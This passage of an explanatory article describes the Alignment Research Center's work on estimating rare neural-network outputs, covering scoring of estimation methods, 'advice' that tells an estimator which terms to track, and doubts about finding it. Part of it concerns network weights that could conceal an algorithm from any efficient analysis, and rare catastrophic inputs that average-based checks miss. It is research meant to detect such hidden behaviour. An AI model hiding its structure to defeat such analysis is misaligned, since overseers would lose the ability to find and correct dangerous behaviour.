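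The best method depends on how the errors are scored. On squared error in the logarithm of the probability, the staged method beat QLD on all three models. When the loss heavily penalised underestimates, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also criticise the original scoring, which first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which would not be available in practice. Without this adjustment, the search methods would have infinite loss because they often return zero for the rarest tokens.

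Search methods score better, but they can't do everything ARC wants. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed to be infeasible to reverse. A search could not feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random immediately gives a good estimate of that code's probability.

### Advice about what to track

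ARC acknowledges that its chained estimates rely on the weights being random. The estimates start from a Gaussian and add the lowest-order corrections, but in a trained network a few specific higher-order terms may matter much more. Raising the cutoff K enough to include those terms would take far too much computation, so ARC proposes giving the estimator "advice", extra information that identifies which terms to track.

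In the example with the shared number s, the advice could be to track the third cumulant of t. That is one number, whereas a layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants. The advice could likewise be to track a tenth-order term.

ARC hopes to update the advice a little after each training step. It compares this to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the starting case and the update extends the result from one step to the next. Each training step contains information that is useful for this update. In plain gradient descent, each example changes a layer's weights along a single pattern, which combines the activations entering the layer with the error signal coming back from the output. A step based on 100 examples therefore changes a 256 × 256 matrix by a combination of at most 100 such patterns, and any new dependence between weights and activations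 must come from them.

The advice might be a new probability distribution for the weights, under which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. For the neuron that computes t, it could describe the weights as random numbers with mean 1/16 instead of mean 0. The third cumulants should add up under that distribution, so an estimator designed for it would keep their sum. ARC regards such a description as a way of compressing the network because it leaves less about the weights to specify.

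### Doubts about finding the advice

ARC doesn't think the compression idea works exactly as stated. A model might begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) to its own weights. The important structure could then be in the function's output, and a compressed description of the weights might not reveal it.

A short description can also be useless in practice. One example, from the personal account ARC published of its research, is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training program and a random seed determine all of its weights, but recovering them means repeating the training. The account suggests that advice might need to be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before, but gives no method for finding them.

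Deliberate concealment is another obstacle. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this way, no efficient analysis of the finished network would find it. ARC therefore wants to record structure as training creates it. This would require access to the whole training run, so the method could not assess a model whose training nobody had monitored.

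The estimator also has to select the right structure. If it chooses advice that improves its estimate of the average loss, it will favour terms that affect common inputs. A catastrophe on one input in a billion adds almost nothing to that average unless its loss is enormous, so the advice could omit the term that causes it. Starting from a definition of catastrophe would focus the search, but someone would have to supply the definition, and the estimator would still have to trace the event back through the network.

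Real inputs add another difficulty, because a chain needs a description of their distribution. ARC proposes to choose a family of distributions, fit it to samples of real data, and calculate the network's behaviour from the fitted distribution. The fit itself can lose accuracy. In the MNIST experiment, replacing the digits with Gaussians lost more accuracy than the closure did in all the hidden layers. Text is much harder to describe than digits, and the account says ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

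Even correct advice might not improve the final estimate, just as accurate higher-order corrections made Henry's 32-layer chain worse. To improve it, the estimator must also carry the missing term through later layers without increasing existing errors.

It is also hard to say what result would count against the proposal. ARC accepts that some heuristic estimates will fail, but holds that a better argument then exists that would explain the failure. One bad estimate cannot refute this, because the right advice might be missing. A fairer test would limit in advance how much computation the search for advice may use, then compare the resulting estimate with sampling. ARC admits that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".
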